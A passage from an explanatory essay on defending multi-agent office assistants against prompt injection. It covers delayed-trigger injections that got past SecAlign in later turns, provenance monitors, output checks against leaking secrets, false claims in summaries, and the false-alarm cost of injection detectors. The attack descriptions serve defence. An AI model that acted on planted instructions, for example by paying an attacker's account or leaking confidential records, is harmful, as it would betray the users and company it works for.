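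Untrusted text must also stay marked as untrusted for as long as the system keeps it. Szczepaniak and colleagues tested SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions planted in data. SecAlign stopped every ordinary injection, but the model still carried out 11.8% of those that wait for a later condition. All the successful attacks took effect in a later turn, when the planted text was part of the conversation history and the model no longer received it as outside data.

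With several agents, the mark has to follow the information from one message to the next. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) proposes a monitor outside the language models that records which messages, tool results and approvals influenced each proposed action. A rule could then block any payment to an account number that came from an outside email unless an employee had confirmed it. Signatures on the messages would protect this record from tampering, but they wouldn't guarantee that the messages are true.

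A detector can still have a place in such a design. In *Twin Agent* (2026), the agent kept away from untrusted content receives only hints derived from that content. The system limits the length of each hint and runs an injection detector on it. Detection is easier here because an attack has to be very short, get past the detector and still persuade the agent. However, the design assumes that such attacks are hard to find.

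### Checks on what leaves the system

Some attackers try to steal information. The stranger might ask the assistant to reply with last month's bank statement. Code that inspects every outgoing message can stop this even if all the agents have accepted the request.

The output check that withstood Deep and colleagues' adaptive attacker was application code that examined each reply before the user received it. No secret leaked in 15,000 attacks. Stronger models also needed such a check. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all eventually revealed every secret when tested with only their default safety settings.

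The conditions favoured the check, because the defender knew exactly which secrets to look for. The office can search outgoing emails for its account numbers in the same way, but it can't list every confidential fact in a contract, and a summary can reveal such a fact in new words. Restricting the recipients is more reliable, since an address is either on a list or not. The mail agent could be allowed to write to colleagues and existing suppliers but need approval to write to anyone else. That would slow replies to new customers, and it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled a supplier's mailbox.

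### False information in a summary

None of these measures can detect whether a permitted message is true. Suppose the stranger falsely writes that the caterer has agreed to wait another month for payment. The email contains no instruction to the assistant, so a detector that looks for injected instructions has nothing to flag. The mail agent summarises the email accurately and the planning agent postpones the invoice, both within their permissions, and the caterer goes unpaid.

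*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) argues that separating instructions from data can't solve this problem. An agent that uses a piece of data must let it influence the result, so false data can lead to a bad decision even if the agent follows no instruction in it. Likewise, CaMeL's quarantined model may return a false amount from a false invoice.

The company can reduce the harm by comparing claims with an independent record. Its accounting software records the invoice's due date, and a rule can require a call to the caterer before anyone changes that date. Summaries can link each statement to the email it came from, so that a reader notices when a claim about the caterer came from a stranger. These checks take time, so the company will reserve them for important decisions. For everything else, it relies on the agents' judgement and on readers who know that a summary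 may be wrong.

### Is a detector still worth having?

One argument for detectors is that they leave fewer attacks for the other defences to handle. Suppose the office receives 1,000 copied injections a year and the agents act on 40% of those they read. A detector that catches 90% of the attacks would reduce the unwanted orders reaching the permission checks and the bookkeeper from 400 to 40. It can also help against attacks that no rule covers, such as an instruction to leave an invoice out of a summary, and alert the company to attacks. Nasr and colleagues, who broke most of the defences they tested, still recommend detectors against unsophisticated attacks.

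The savings depend on the false-alarm rate, however, because false alarms can make a detector expensive to use even if it is cheap to run. With 2,000 messages a day, a rate of 1% produces about 7,300 false alarms a year, against 900 real ones in this example. The best detectors in Liu's comparison blocked almost no harmless tasks, while ProtectAI v2 blocked more than two thirds, so the case for a good detector tested on the company's own messages is stronger than the case for detectors in general.

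The opposing view is that safety should not depend on a probabilistic filter. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) argues that processors can stop data in memory from running as code, but defences against prompt injection can't enforce the equivalent rule for language, so the system needs policy checks outside the model. This argument holds for a determined attacker, because at a 4% chance per try, 100 independent tries against the same detector and agents would give a 98% chance of at least one unwanted order (1 − 0.96¹⁰⁰). Catching nine attacks in ten is not enough if that order is for an irreversible payment.

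But a tired bookkeeper can also miss an attack, and a rule can contain mistakes or allow more than its author intended. The argument against relying on a detector is therefore strongest where the company can state exactly what must never happen, such as a payment to an unknown account, and block it in code. No such rule is available for a false claim in an otherwise ordinary email, so the company has to choose among checks that will sometimes fail.
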